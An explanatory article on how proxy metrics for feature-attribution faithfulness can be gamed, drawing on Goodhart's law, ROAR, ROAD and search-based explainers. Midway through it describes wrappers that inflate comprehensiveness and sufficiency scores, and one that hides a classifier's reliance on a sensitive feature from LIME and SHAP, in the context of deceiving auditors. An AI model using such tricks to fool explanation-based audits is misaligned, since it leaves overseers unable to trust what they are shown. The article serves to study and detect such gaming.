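# Metric gaming in learned attribution methods, and how to tell it from real improvement

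## What does it mean to game an attribution metric?

Developers and auditors use attribution methods to work out which parts of a machine-learning model's input, training data or internal machinery produced a given output. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre sees far more cancer cases and adds a small timestamp to the corner of its images. The detector may just learn to look for the timestamp, and an attribution method should reveal this.

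Researchers have no answer key for attributions, so they score attribution methods with substitute measures, called proxy metrics. Many newer methods use an optimiser to adjust the attributions until they do well on the same kind of measure. Metric gaming happens when this raises the score without making the attributions more accurate.

A sentiment classifier, which sorts text into positive and negative, labels the film review "A brilliant, moving film" positive with a confidence of 0.95. An attribution for this output scores each word by how much it contributed, perhaps 0.6 for *brilliant*, 0.3 for *moving*, 0.1 for *film* and 0 for *a*. Some methods skip the scores and only highlight a word or two, and researchers call the highlighted words a rationale. An attribution can also cover the pixels of an image, the examples in a training set, the passages a chatbot retrieved before answering,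 or the components inside a network.

### Fixed formulas and learned methods

Older attribution methods apply a fixed formula. The simplest uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how this can go wrong with a one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, so the feature matters, but the curve has flattened by x = 1 and the gradient there is only 0.034. Integrated gradients, a later formula, averages the gradient along the path from a neutral baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance, which gives the full 0.993.

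Integrated gradients is the better formula here, but neither formula can adapt to a metric. The model, the input and the baseline fully determine the attributions each formula produces. A metric can influence the result only through people, who may prefer whichever formula or baseline scores best.

Learned methods search for their attributions, and there are several families of them:

- Optimised masks: for one input at a time, an optimiser looks for the features whose removal or retention changes the output most. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cite early examples for images.
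- Trained explainers: developers train a separate network once, on many inputs, and it then outputs attributions in a single pass.
- Learned circuits: an optimiser picks out a subset of the model's internal components that carries out a task without the rest.
- Learned scores for training data or context: developers fit a function that predicts how the output would change if certain training examples or source passages were missing.

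In all of these, training improves some number that is often closely related to the one in the results table, and sometimes the same. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions DeepFaith, a framework that trains an explainer on ten faithfulness metrics at once.

### Why nobody can measure faithfulness directly

An attribution should be faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe faithfulness as how accurately an attribution reflects the model's true reasoning process. This process is not directly observable, so Sun (2026) concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that every assessment of faithfulness relies on proxies, each with its own assumptions.

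Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to judge explanations instead, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need it. For similar reasons, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to train on. Zhou and colleagues add that, in practice, the accidental shortcuts that attribution methods ought to find in real data are the ones nobody knows about yet.

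The owner of a neural network can print out every weight and every intermediate value, but no line in that printout of several billion multiplications shows that *brilliant* counted for more than *film*. Working that out from the printout requires an attribution method, which is what is being tested.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified, because it requires an explanation to be accurate about the model but leaves open what the explanation means. Highlighting *brilliant*, for example, could mean that the positive verdict depends on that word, or that the word is enough to support the verdict. One of these claims can be true of a model while the other is false.

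### The four removal metrics

The usual workaround is to remove the highlighted words and check whether the output changes, as it should if those words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of test to the assumption, which they report without endorsing, that some parts of an input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently.

Write f for the model's confidence in the class it originally predicted, x for the full input, R for the highlighted features alone, and x∖R for the input with those features removed. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked rationales, define two metrics:

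comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖R), where higher is better

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R), where lower is better

Some later papers, including *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), flip the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better there too. Readers comparing tables therefore have to check which version each one uses. When a method gives scores but no rationale, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring words, up to the average number that human annotators highlighted in that dataset. They also offer a version averaged over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

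Insertion and deletion come from Petsiuk and colleagues, who devised them for images. Both use the whole ranking. Deletion removes features one after another, most important first, and tracks the confidence as it falls. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred input and restores features in the same order. Let pₖ be the confidence after removing the top k of n features, and qₖ the confidence with only the top k present. The area under each curve (AUC), by the trapezoid rule, is

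deletion AUC = (½p₀ + p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁ + ½pₙ) / n, where lower is better

insertion AUC = (½q₀ + q₁ + … + qₙ₋₁ + ½qₙ) / n, where higher is better

Hsia and colleagues group deletion with comprehensiveness, because both test whether the features were necessary, and insertion with sufficiency, because both test whether the features were enough. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) still lists all four among the common tests of faithfulness. For attribution to training data and context, the usual proxy is a related metric, the linear datamodeling score, which compares predicted with measured effects over many subsets.

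Now back to the film review. Suppose the classifier gives these (invented) confidences when it receives only some of the words:

| Words the classifier receives | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| A brilliant moving film | 0.95 |
| brilliant moving film | 0.95 |
| brilliant moving | 0.95 |
| brilliant | 0.90 |
| A moving film | 0.90 |
| A film | 0.55 |
| A | 0.50 |
| (nothing) | 0.50 |

The attribution ranked the words *brilliant*, *moving*, *film*, *a*. Deleting them in that order takes the confidence from 0.95 through 0.90, 0.55 and 0.50 to 0.50, so

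deletion AUC = (0.475 + 0.90 + 0.55 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 4 ≈ 0.67

Inserting them in that order takes it from 0.50 through 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95 to 0.95, so

insertion AUC = (0.25 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.475) / 4 ≈ 0.88

The reverse ranking would score worse on both metrics, with 0.88 on deletion and 0.67 on insertion, which means that so far the metrics work as expected.

The other two metrics need a rationale. If the method highlights only *brilliant*, then

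comprehensiveness = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05

sufficiency = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05

The same highlighted word gets an excellent sufficiency score and a dismal comprehensiveness score because the review contains two words of praise, and either is enough without the other. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an OR function, where the first feature removed looks useless because the prediction barely changes. The low comprehensiveness score reflects the redundancy in the review and doesn't show that the classifier ignored *brilliant*.

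Highlighting both *brilliant* and *moving* raises comprehensiveness to 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 and brings sufficiency to a perfect 0. Highlighting all four words raises comprehensiveness further, to 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, and keeps sufficiency at 0. The best available pair of scores therefore goes to an explanation that gives no information about which words matter. An optimiser that was free to choose the number of words would quickly arrive at this solution. Zhou and colleagues warn that a score of their own has the same weakness, calling it "hackable" by selecting every feature. Capping the length of the rationale prevents this particular form of gaming.

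The lower rows of the table show a less obvious weakness. Nobody would write "A film" as a review, and the classifier's training data probably contained nothing like it. The confidence of 0.55 may reflect the missing praise, or it may just be what this classifier outputs on a strange fragment. Images have the same problem, and the result also depends on what fills the missing regions. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval patch restored to a blank canvas might be mistaken for a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, and report that this gives every method a higher score. For deletion, they paint the removed regions a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer what is in small blurred areas from their surroundings.

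The metrics can also contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity (the average squared gap between the output changes an attribution predicts and the changes that occur) can each rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from the others. So a method may do better on one metric and worse on another even if nobody has exploited a loophole.

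### Goodhart's law

A proxy can work well until someone starts optimizing for it. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The better-known wording, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits to Strathern, is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

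Goodhart's law is more a slogan than a mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways it can occur, and distinguishes the goal G that someone cares about from the metric M that they can observe. For attribution, G is faithfulness and M is a score such as insertion AUC.

In the *regressional* variant, M equals G plus noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for lucky noise. If a lab trains the same explainer from fifty random starting points and reports the best insertion score, that score reflects some luck as well as any skill. If G and the noise are both normally distributed with equal spread, about half of the winner's lead over the average is luck.

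In the *extremal* variant, optimisation reaches cases where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. For example, an optimised mask might keep a scatter of pixels unlike any photograph, and the classifier might classify it very confidently for reasons unrelated to the original image.

The *causal* variant occurs when an intervention changes the link between M and what it is meant to measure, most simply by changing M directly. For example, if a team replaces the blur in its deletion test with flat grey, confidence may fall faster and every method's score may improve, even though no attribution has changed.

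The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with different aims. For example, a lender that knows which metric its auditor uses could try many attribution methods and submit one that scores well but leaves the applicant's postcode out of the top reasons.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that these often occur together, and that how much they matter depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. Learned methods deserve separate treatment because adjusting millions of parameters by gradient descent optimises the proxy much more strongly than choosing among six formulas, and can reach unusual regions of the input space that no person would have tried.

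Some variants are also easier to correct for than others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind, which it illustrates with drafting basketball players on height alone, the easiest to beat, since someone who knows roughly how noisy the metric is can discount high scores accordingly. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes abruptly. Even plain noise can do real damage, depending on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and discrepancy, and finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. But when the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher M goes with a lower G among the highest-scoring candidates. It is hard to know how the discrepancy is distributed for insertion AUC, or for any other attribution metric, when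 G can't be observed.

### Genuine gains and gamed gains

Suppose a new method raises the average insertion AUC on some dataset from 0.80 to 0.88. The gain is genuine if the score rose because the attributions more accurately reflect what the model used, and gamed if it rose without a matching rise in faithfulness. Many real gains are presumably part genuine and part gamed.

This definition does not depend on intent. An optimiser has no intentions, and a researcher can publish a gamed gain in good faith. Optimising a method for the metric does not count against the method either. Hsia and colleagues, although their paper attacks the metrics, insist that optimising a metric within the rules should not count as "mere 'gaming'", because benchmarks are meant to inspire such efforts. Their example is ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark, where lowering the error rate took real advances in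 computer vision. What matters is whether a method can improve its score without producing better attributions.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this easier to apply by defining faithfulness with two conditions. Under *agreement*, the attribution scores must predict, within some tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input. Under *validity*, the interventions must be of a kind that the model met in training, so that its responses to them are meaningful. A method can improve on agreement alone by better predicting how the model reacts to fragments that it never learned to handle. In the film review example, the comprehensiveness of 0.40 is weak evidence until someone shows that the classifier's training included texts like "A film".

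Judging whether an improvement is genuine also requires stating what the method is supposed to do better. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the "principal reasons" for the refusal. A method might get better at naming reasons that suffice for a refusal without getting better at naming reasons that the refusal depended on. Whether that is progress depends on what the applicant is entitled to conclude from the notice, which no metric can determine.

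### What gaming is not

Gaming a metric most closely resembles overfitting to a test set. A team that keeps adjusting its method against the same 200 reviews will end up with a score that partly reflects the quirks of those reviews. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* reasonably treats overfitting as an instance of the law, but the remedy is different. Testing on fresh reviews exposes overfitting, because the score drops, but it doesn't expose a flaw in the metric itself, since the explanation that highlights every word would still get top marks on a million new reviews.

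Deception by the model's owner is also related to metric gaming but distinct from it. Hsia and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who wrapped a classifier so that two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, would not show a sensitive feature as the most important one even though the classifier relied on it. Both methods probe a model with altered inputs, and the wrapper exploited the differences between those inputs and real data. It manipulated the explanation to mislead readers, whereas metric gaming manipulates the explanation's score. Both can use similar techniques. Hsia and colleagues also wrapped a classifier, but they inflated only the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of its explanations, leaving its predictions and explanations on ordinary test inputs unchanged.

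Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and it is easy to mistake for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions with the system than without it, even though none of the highlights explain what the model did. Judging attributions by plausibility can also penalise faithful ones. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful attribution will highlight road, and a human grader who has drawn a box around the car will give it a lower score.

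In the ERASER results, agreement with human annotators and comprehensiveness ranked two attribution methods in opposite orders. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which a network computes internally to set how much each word counts, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's responses on altered copies of the text. Attention agreed better with the words that annotators had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, scoring 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Comprehensiveness is only a proxy for faithfulness, so these figures don't show which method was more faithful. They do show that agreement with human annotators can't be used to check whether a gain in comprehensiveness is real.

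## Can scores rise while the explanations stay the same?

They can, because removal metrics depend on how a model responds to inputs with parts removed, and those responses can change while its predictions and explanations on real inputs stay the same. In the film review example, the comprehensiveness of highlighting *brilliant* and *moving* depended on the classifier's confidence in "A film", a fragment that was probably not in its training data. That confidence could just as well have been 0.05 or 0.95, which would have made the comprehensiveness 0.90 or 0 instead of 0.40.

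### Inputs the model never learned to handle

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A standard image classifier labelled 76.7% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. They then trained the same kind of network from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and it reached 63.5%. So the remaining pixels held most of the information needed to name the object, and most of the drop in accuracy occurred because the first network had not been trained on images like these.

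Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that there is a problem but disagree about what it is. They argue that when a particular trained model loses confidence after features are removed, the removal caused the drop, and that how it would have reacted after different training is a question about a different model. They worry instead about what determines the model's reaction. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and an attribution method then replaces each word with a placeholder that never appeared in training. Every attribution now depends on the classifier's confidence for the placeholder, which comes largely from the random starting weights and the training settings, whereas people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from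 data.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a large language model may refuse to answer an unnatural prompt, and a removal metric would count that refusal as a large effect of the missing words. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that with common ways of removing a token, such as erasing it or inserting a placeholder, attribution rankings differed markedly between models fine-tuned for a task and general instruction-following models. The likely reason is that the altered text was out-of-distribution for the general models.

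### A wrapper that raises the score

Hsia and colleagues showed how far someone could exploit this. They kept the classifier and the attribution method as they were and added a wrapper, a layer of software that intercepts each text before the classifier sees it. They built it as follows:

1. They ran the attribution method on the training texts and took the top 10% of words in each as its explanation.
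2. They made two damaged copies of each text, one with only the highlighted words and one without them, and labelled both with the class that the classifier had predicted for the full text.
3. They trained a second network, the case detector, to recognise which kind of text it receives. With two classes there are five cases: an original, the highlighted words from a positive or a negative text, and the remainder of a positive or a negative text.
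4. They set a response for each case. The wrapper passes originals to the classifier, which responds as usual. For the highlighted words from a positive text, it reports a confidence of 1 in "positive". For the remainder of a positive text, it reports 0.

In the film review example, highlighting only *brilliant* gave a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and a sufficiency of −0.05, with the sign of sufficiency flipped so that higher is better. With a perfect detector, the confidence stays at 0.95 for the full review but becomes 1 for *brilliant* alone and 0 for the rest. Comprehensiveness therefore rises to 0.95 and sufficiency to 0.05, although the prediction for the review and the highlighted word haven't changed.

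The two scores now add up to 1, which is the most they can ever reach. Writing c for the confidence on the full text,

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = [c − f(x∖R)] + [f(R) − c] = f(R) − f(x∖R)

The c cancels, leaving the difference between two confidences, each between 0 and 1. A model that is very confident on full texts can gain more on comprehensiveness and less on sufficiency, but the maximum total is the same.

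On the film reviews in the ERASER benchmark, Hsia and colleagues got these results:

| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness, bare → wrapped | Sufficiency (higher is better), bare → wrapped | Sum, bare → wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
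| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of how well it predicts the labels, was 92.4 in every row, with and without the wrapper. Random highlights do not depend on the classifier, yet their comprehensiveness with the wrapper was well above LIME's 0.38 without it.

Most of the gain is in comprehensiveness because the bare classifier was still 77.7% confident, on average, after losing the highlighted words, so its confidence had a lot of room to fall. It was already 85.8% confident on the highlighted words alone, which left less room to rise. The detector's mistakes kept most of the sums below 1. For LIME on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where the detector was 99.8% accurate, the sum rose from 0.16 to 1.00.

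The paper prints identical scores for random highlights on film reviews and on BoolQ, so one of those rows may be a copying error. The pattern still holds on two other ERASER datasets, where the comprehensiveness of random highlights rose from 0.10 to 0.75 (MultiRC) and from 0.04 to 0.91 (FEVER). On FEVER the model's predictions changed slightly, and F1 fell from 90.7 to 90.0.

### What the wrapper means for honest methods

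The wrapper built by Hsia and colleagues proves that predictions and explanations on real inputs do not determine the score. Two systems can make the same predictions and highlight the same words on every real review, yet one can score 0.07 and the other 0.80. The wrapper is not evidence that any published gain is false, because Hsia and colleagues raised the score by changing the model, while someone developing an honest attribution method keeps the model fixed and changes only which features the method highlights.

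Removing the highlighted words sends the wrapped system's confidence to zero because the detector recognizes that the text is damaged. Confidence falls in the same way when the highlighted words are random, so the score doesn't measure how the system handles a whole review. A defender of the metrics might argue that the wrapped system is a different model, for which the highlighted words do matter, but the drop in confidence supports this only for damaged texts.

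Comparisons between models are the most exposed to this problem. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) zeroes the top-ranked 5% to 30% of features in a standard model and a new design. The new design loses more performance, which the paper treats as a sign of stronger faithfulness, but it could also mean that the new design copes worse with zeroed features. As a useful control, the paper also zeroes random features, which does less harm in both models. This supports the rankings within each model but doesn't show which model's rankings are more faithful.

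Comparing several methods on one model is safer because the model's quirks are the same for all of them, but those quirks may affect some methods more than others. One method might leave whole phrases behind while another leaves scattered single words, and a method that searches thousands of candidates can find fragments that happen to make the model extremely confident.

### Retraining on the damaged images

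Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network so that it adapts to images with pixels removed. Their procedure, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The better the method is at finding the pixels that matter, the further accuracy should fall. They tested shares from 10% to 90%, training five networks for each. On all three of their image datasets, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and a gradient variant called guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

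ROAR takes a lot of computation, and it tests a retrained network instead of the one that needed explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. They also acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every copy of some redundant information is removed, so they test many removal levels.

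One of Hooker and colleagues' own tests shows how much changing the network can matter. They generated data with sixteen features, only four of which carried any signal about the label, and removed the features in the worst order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features. They count this as a success for ROAR. But in their formula, all sixteen features also share a source of noise, and a linear model can use the twelve uninformative features to estimate and subtract that noise. The original model therefore had a reason to rely on those features, and a faithful attribution should show that, but ROAR measured where the information was in the data rather than what the model used.

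Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR also scores some shapes of removed region higher than others. On a dataset of bird photographs, they removed half of each image, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy with the scattered pixels missing and 28.2% with the rectangle missing. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a much better explanation, even though neither choice contains any information about a classifier.

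They then blurred the maps from real attribution methods. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, although some of the differences were small. Smoothness alone accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy among unblurred maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported an example of this effect. Its method scored slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps eliminated the difference.

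Song and colleagues point out that blurring a finished map cannot add information about the model, because processing a signal can't create new information about its source (the data processing inequality). That doesn't quite prove that all the gains were false, since a noisy map may contain the right region buried under speckle, and blurring could bring it out. The random rectangles are stronger evidence, because there was nothing in them to bring out. Song and colleagues recommend that researchers report the smoothness of the maps next to the scores rather than abandon ROAR.

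### Holes that give away the class

ROAR also leaks information through the shape of the removed region, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, and ROAR paints over it in a constant colour. The retrained network can then predict the class from the position of the painted patch, so accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad score.

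Rong and colleagues tested how much information about an image's class real masks contain by training a network on the masks alone, with no image content. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

They express the leak in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the class C, the mask M and the damaged image x′,

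I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side governs how accurate a retrained network can be. The score should depend only on I(x′; C | M), the information in the surviving pixels once the mask is known. I(M; C) is the information in the mask alone. When the fill colour makes the mask visible in the damaged image, x′ already contains M, so I(M; C | x′) is zero and cannot offset I(M; C).

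Their alternative, remove-and-debias (ROAD), makes the patch harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each direct neighbour by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12, and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together.

This made the evaluation much more consistent. Researchers can remove the most important pixels first or the least important first, and both orders should rank the attribution methods similarly. The rank correlation between the two orders rose from −0.01 with a constant fill colour to 0.61 with the new fill. Rankings with and without retraining also came to agree closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so ROAD skips the retraining. Evaluating one method took about 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

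Consistent rankings can still be wrong. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons. If both removal orders favour smooth maps, their rankings will agree because of that shared bias. ROAD also relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, a property that words in a sentence lack.

### Gentler ways to remove a word

Sarpong and Commey describe realistic replacement, in which a generative model fills the gap with something that could plausibly have been there, as the principled fix, but they note that somebody then has to validate the generative model too. Hase and colleagues tested a version of this for text, using accuracy after random removals as a sign of how familiar the damaged text was to the classifier. Averaging over a language model's suggestions for the gap often gave accuracy more than 10 points lower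 than the best alternatives, inserting a placeholder or blocking the network from attending to the missing word. Some of that loss may be legitimate, since a model filling the gap in "a ___ film" might well suggest *dull*, which could change the meaning of the text.

Another approach is soft masking, in which the metric keeps or removes each word at random, with a probability set by its attribution score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found a simple way to inflate the metric's results. A method that assigns higher attribution scores overall keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, which tends to improve its results in both. For example, taking the square root of every attribution score would raise all those between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of the words. The paper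 corrects for this by raising each method's scores to whatever power makes the expected share of retained words the same for all methods, which exactly cancels the effect of taking the square root. However, the metric still removes words by setting their internal representation to zero, which was up to 10 points worse than inserting a placeholder in Hase and colleagues' tests.

### Training the model on masked inputs

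Hase and colleagues prefer to change the model's training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label. The model then learns which label usually goes with a fragment, so its confidence in "A film" would reflect how often reviews with such remnants were positive. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points. Unlike ROAR, this method lets researchers test individual explanations on the model that does the task. EVAL-X, a related proposal, trains a separate model to judge explanations, and Hsia and colleagues found a way to game that too.

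The results also give some evidence about honest methods. One of these, random search, tries many sets of highlighted words and keeps the set with the best score. On BoolQ, its comprehensiveness was 0.56 on ordinary models and 0.32 on mask-trained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to find when the damaged inputs are unfamiliar, because more of them push the model's confidence towards 0 or 1. The difference may also have a cause unrelated to gaming, since a model trained on fragments should cope better with missing words, however faithful the highlights are.

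The ranking of the methods also changed in places. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Anchors beat LIME on sufficiency by 0.12 to 0.20 with ordinary models (lower is better in this version of the metric), but LIME beat Anchors by 0.27 to 0.31 with mask-trained models. A local search that optimises the metric directly still came first in 19 of the 20 comparisons in the main results, counting both kinds of model. Its advantage evidently didn't depend on the classifier being unfamiliar with masked text.

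Mask training can't help someone who has to explain a model that is already in use, because retraining produces a different model. Hase and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that mask training removes all influence of the random starting weights. The training fragments are chosen at random, while an attribution method chooses its fragments systematically, so some of the method's fragments may still be unlike those the model was trained on.

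Guide Labs took the idea further with Steerling-8B, the language model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It learns by reconstructing text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, has been replaced by a mask token. The mask token therefore comes to represent missing information, and a partly masked prompt is a kind of input the model was trained on throughout. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

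Steerling-8B attributes an output to the words of a prompt using integrated gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. This method evaluates blends of the mask token and the real token, but in training each position holds only one or the other. The paper describes the path from the baseline to the real word as made up of states the model was trained on, which is strictly true only of the two ends. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern the human-readable concepts built into the model, and none measures whether the scores for input words predict the effect of masking those words.

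## Why optimise an attribution for the metric that judges it?

The usual way of developing an attribution method also relies on the metric, but only after the method is built. Researchers start from an intuition about importance, build an explainer around it, and recommend it if it beats its rivals on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone should take this indirect route. A direct search for the highest-scoring explanation should find the best one if the scores measure quality, and if they don't, they give no reason to prefer one explainer to another.

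### Searching for the best score

Zhou and Shah say that an explanation solves a metric if no other explanation of the same input scores higher. Occlusion, an old method, already solves a metric called deletion rank correlation. Occlusion scores each word by how much the model's confidence falls when that word alone is removed. Deletion rank correlation compares an attribution's ranking of the words with the effects of those same removals, so it always gives occlusion a perfect 1.

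Comprehensiveness and sufficiency take more work. Zhou and Shah average both over every cut-off, from removing no words to removing all of them, and look for the ranking with the largest difference between the two. With pₖ again the confidence without the top k words and qₖ the confidence with only those words,

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = average over k of (qₖ − pₖ)

This is almost exactly insertion AUC minus deletion AUC.

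The film-review sentences in their test set average 19 words, which can be ranked in more than 10¹⁷ ways. Beam search avoids trying them all. It tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, extends each with every remaining word, keeps the best 100 again, and continues until it has placed every word. This works because the k-th term depends only on which words are in the top k, so a partial ranking already has a partial score.

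The search reached a difference of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP (which averages each word's effect over many combinations of the other words) and 0.006 for random scores. A search that kept only one partial ranking at a time still reached 0.697, and it took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME.

### Tests the search did not optimise

The search was almost guaranteed to win on the metric it optimised, so Zhou and Shah also tested it on four others. One is the share of words that must be removed, in order of importance, before the predicted class changes. The search did best here, at 25.2%, compared with 28.1% for LIME and 36.1% for SHAP. But this metric uses the same sequence of deletions as comprehensiveness, so it is hardly a separate test. The search scored 0.438 on deletion rank correlation, behind LIME at 0.527. It was also slightly behind LIME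 on how often removing the top word alone changes the class. Random scores did best on the fourth metric, which Zhou and Shah trace to a flaw in the metric.

They also considered whether the search attacks the model by finding words that matter only in one odd fragment. If it did, its advantage should vanish once the ranking changes a little. When they added random noise to the ranks, with a standard deviation of up to four places, the search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of the other methods but stayed the highest. So the advantage doesn't depend on an exact ranking. It could still depend on how the model handles texts with missing words in general, because the noisy rankings also produce such texts.

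The most informative test used planted clues. Zhou and Shah gave the reviews random labels, so that the original text no longer predicted anything, and then added clues that did. A clue was a single word such as *awful*, a sentence such as "Not worth the money!", or a systematic choice between similar words such as *a* and *the*. A model can do well on this data only by using the clues, and the explainers have no access to the list of clues. Precision is the share of clue words that an explainer puts at the top of its ranking:

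| Planted clue | Search | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, in both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Sentence, in both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Sentence, in one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Replaced words, in both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Replaced words, in one class only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The search leads clearly on its own metric, but here it leads in only one row. Zhou and Shah explain that row by how the metric works. The best-scoring explanation was most accurate where removing a clue sentence produced the kind of input the model had seen in training. When only positive reviews contain a clue, removing it makes a positive review look like the many negative ones in the training data. When both classes contain clues, removing the clue leaves a text with none, which the model never learned to handle.

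Zhou and Shah conclude that practitioners should use the search explainer. Their results support a more modest claim, that optimising the metric did no visible harm to accuracy on planted clues and helped in one case. Zhou and Shah also point out that anyone can turn any explainer into a metric by measuring how far other explanations are from its output, and that explainer will then come first. A perfect score is therefore worth only as much as the metric behind it. They would rather judge an explanation by whether it helps people do something useful, such as finding a spurious correlation.

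### Search on an equal budget

A search might also score better just because it runs the model more often. Hase and colleagues controlled for this by allowing most methods the same number of passes through the model, about 1,000 per explanation. Their parallel local search starts from ten random sets of highlighted words. At each step it tries a neighbouring set and moves there only if the score improves.

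On BoolQ, with ordinary models, the local search scored 0.73 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.56 for random search, 0.52 for LIME and 0.17 for integrated gradients. On sufficiency, random search beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons. This casts doubt on both LIME and the metric, since random search has no theory of what makes a word important and only keeps the guess with the best score. Hase and colleagues say that researchers should be comfortable optimising both scores once a model has trained on masked inputs. But their comparison of methods uses only the two scores that the search optimises, so it shows how high the scores can go but not whether the highlighted words are the right ones.

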